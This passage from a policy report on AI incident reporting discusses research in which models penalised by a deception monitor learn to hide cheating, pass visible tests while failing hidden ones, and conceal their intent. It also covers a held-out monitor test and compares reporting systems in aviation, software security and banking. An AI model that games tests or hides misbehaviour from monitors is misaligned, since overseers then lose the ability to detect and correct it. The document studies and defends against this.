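In the example, checking one report in seven removes concealment. Checking half of them makes concealment return for tasks with *w* between 12.5% and 75%, because an unsure agent is too likely to lose its reward for an honest mistake. Checking very few encourages the agent to give up on solvable tasks. The right share of reports to check depends on *d*, which the developer cannot learn from the monitor's alarms.

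Hochberg therefore proposes a test with a second monitor that the developer never uses in training. If the training monitor catches concealed cheating with probability *d*, the second monitor catches it with probability *d*′, and it occurs in a share *κ* of runs, the two monitors' alarm rates should differ by (*d*′ − *d*)*κ*. With *d* at 0.2, *d*′ at 0.6 and concealed cheating in 10% of runs, the difference is 4 percentage points. A difference of zero is less informative, since the cheating may have stopped or both monitors may be missing it equally often. The test also assumes that the monitors have the same rate of false alarms and detect open cheating equally well.

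The results follow from the assumptions, but nobody has shown that the conditions hold when companies train large language models. The basic version models the agent as having a separate policy for each level of belief. In simulations of a single network, concealed cheating that was very rare at first did not always spread. The reward for reports often failed unless it came before the penalty.

Hochberg also reanalysed 266 published training runs in which models could pass visible coding tests while failing hidden ones. As the penalty for apparent deception rose, fewer runs had a gap of more than 30 percentage points between visible and hidden test scores, from 21 of 29 with no penalty to 13 of 90 at the highest penalty. These results don't suggest that penalties usually backfire, though the penalised runs had penalties throughout and did not test a patch for a known failure. The monitor's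 scores could still mislead, since 75 of the 119 runs that scored as honest had gaps above 10 points.

An earlier experiment that Hochberg cites provides direct evidence that concealment can happen. Researchers penalised a model whenever a second model caught it cheating, and after long training it still cheated but no longer revealed its intent. The agents in the Hugging Face breach also tried to disguise some of their actions, but investigators did not establish that training against a monitor had caused this.

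The paper also does not show that fining companies makes them hide incidents. The same reasoning might apply to a company that can easily hide them, but employees may speak up and victims keep their own logs, and Hochberg models neither. He recommends that developers report their fixes to an independent body, stating whether each fix penalised the failure or removed its cause, and whether an independent monitor confirmed the result. The shared record should have a ninth field for this.

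### Three systems that work

Other industries have shared reports of sensitive failures for decades. Wei and Heim studied nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and discuss whether the agency that runs a system is also a regulator. This distinction mattered in American aviation. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting programme, but pilots had little reason to confide in the body that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no such power, took over the reports the next year.

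Pilots, controllers and mechanics still report near misses to NASA, whose staff remove the names before sharing the lessons. The FAA will generally waive the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days, though it can still record the violation. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents, and it is much narrower than the immunity Bessent rejected.

Most AI safety institutes, like NASA, have no power to punish. But anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI than in aviation, because a description of a frontier model can identify its developer, while a pilot is one of hundreds of thousands. People who file aviation reports also describe their own mistakes, whereas an AI engineer would be describing an employer's, so a similar system for AI would need to protect the engineer from the employer as well as from the government.

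Sharing is easier in software security because less information is shared about each problem. Since 1999 the CVE programme, run by MITRE with US government funding, has given publicly known vulnerabilities a number and a short description. A researcher in Japan and a hospital in Canada can use the number to confirm they mean the same flaw. Hundreds of organisations can issue numbers under common rules, and a company can reserve one privately while it prepares a fix. Relying on one sponsor is risky, however, and in April 2025 the programme came within a day of losing its funding.

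AI incidents could use similar numbers, but these would have to identify events rather than flaws, since one flaw may cause 50 incidents and one incident may involve several flaws. Repairs are also harder to confirm in AI models than in other software. Engineers can usually rerun a program to check that a repair worked, but an AI model may fail in only one run out of 100 and, if Hochberg is right, may learn to conceal the failure from the test.

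Information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) handle more sensitive material. Banking, energy and other industries began forming them after a US presidential directive in 1998. Members usually pay a fee, receive warnings about attacks on others, and follow rules about who else may see each warning. This works because a criminal who attacks one bank will probably try the next, so a warning can be useful the same day.

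Gekker and colleagues propose an ISAC for AI, or a similar body, that would put speed ahead of completeness. Membership could also change the incentives behind the collective action problem. In the earlier example of five developers, a developer that disclosed a failure lost 3 units and each of the others gained 1. If only contributors could see the reports, a developer that joined four others would gain 4 and lose 3, so joining would benefit it. With only two others, it would gain 2 and lose 3, so no developer would want to join first. A safe harbor that cut the loss from disclosure from 3 to 1 would make joining worthwhile even with only two others.

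The comparison with banks is limited because a bank that reports an attack is usually the victim, while a developer reporting a control incident may be responsible for harm to someone else. A members-only center would also exclude independent researchers and the people harmed, so it could not replace a public record.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

On 18 September 2026, GovAI published seven recommendations for lawmakers. Most would need legislation if they were to bind developers, but an institute could start on parts of them with its existing powers:

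| Recommendation | What an institute could do without new law |
|---|---|
| 1. Make near misses reportable | Accept voluntary reports |
| 2. Cover incidents in training, evaluation and internal use | Ask for these reports in its testing agreements |
| 3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events | Offer investigators and agree terms with developers before an incident |
| 4. Require more reliable ways to trace agents to whoever runs them | Develop and test tracing methods |
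| 5. Specify which data developers must preserve | Publish a specification and follow it in its own tests |
| 6. Pilot safe harbors for early, candid reports | Promise confidentiality within existing law |
| 7. Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | Retest fixes with the developer's consent and circulate anonymous lessons |

The fourth and fifth remedies suit an institute best, because it could do the technical work before lawmakers acted. Its testers would add most to the seventh. An institute with access to the model could run a monitor that the developer had never used in training, and so check whether a reported fix had removed the fault or hidden it.

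The sixth is harder than it looks because an institute can promise not to publish a report but cannot stop a court from ordering its release or a prosecutor from using it. Anyone running a pilot would therefore have to tell developers exactly which officials had agreed to be bound by the promise. The EU AI Office has more discretion than the other institutes because it can decide how to use its own enforcement powers and can revise its guidelines on what counts as a serious incident.

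The third recommendation would be easiest to arrange in advance. After a breach, a developer has lawyers to consult and a reputation to protect, and may bargain over dates and documents, as OpenAI did with METR. An agreement signed beforehand could specify who investigates and what they may examine. Without a law, the developer could still withdraw, but it would have to do so publicly if the agreement was public.
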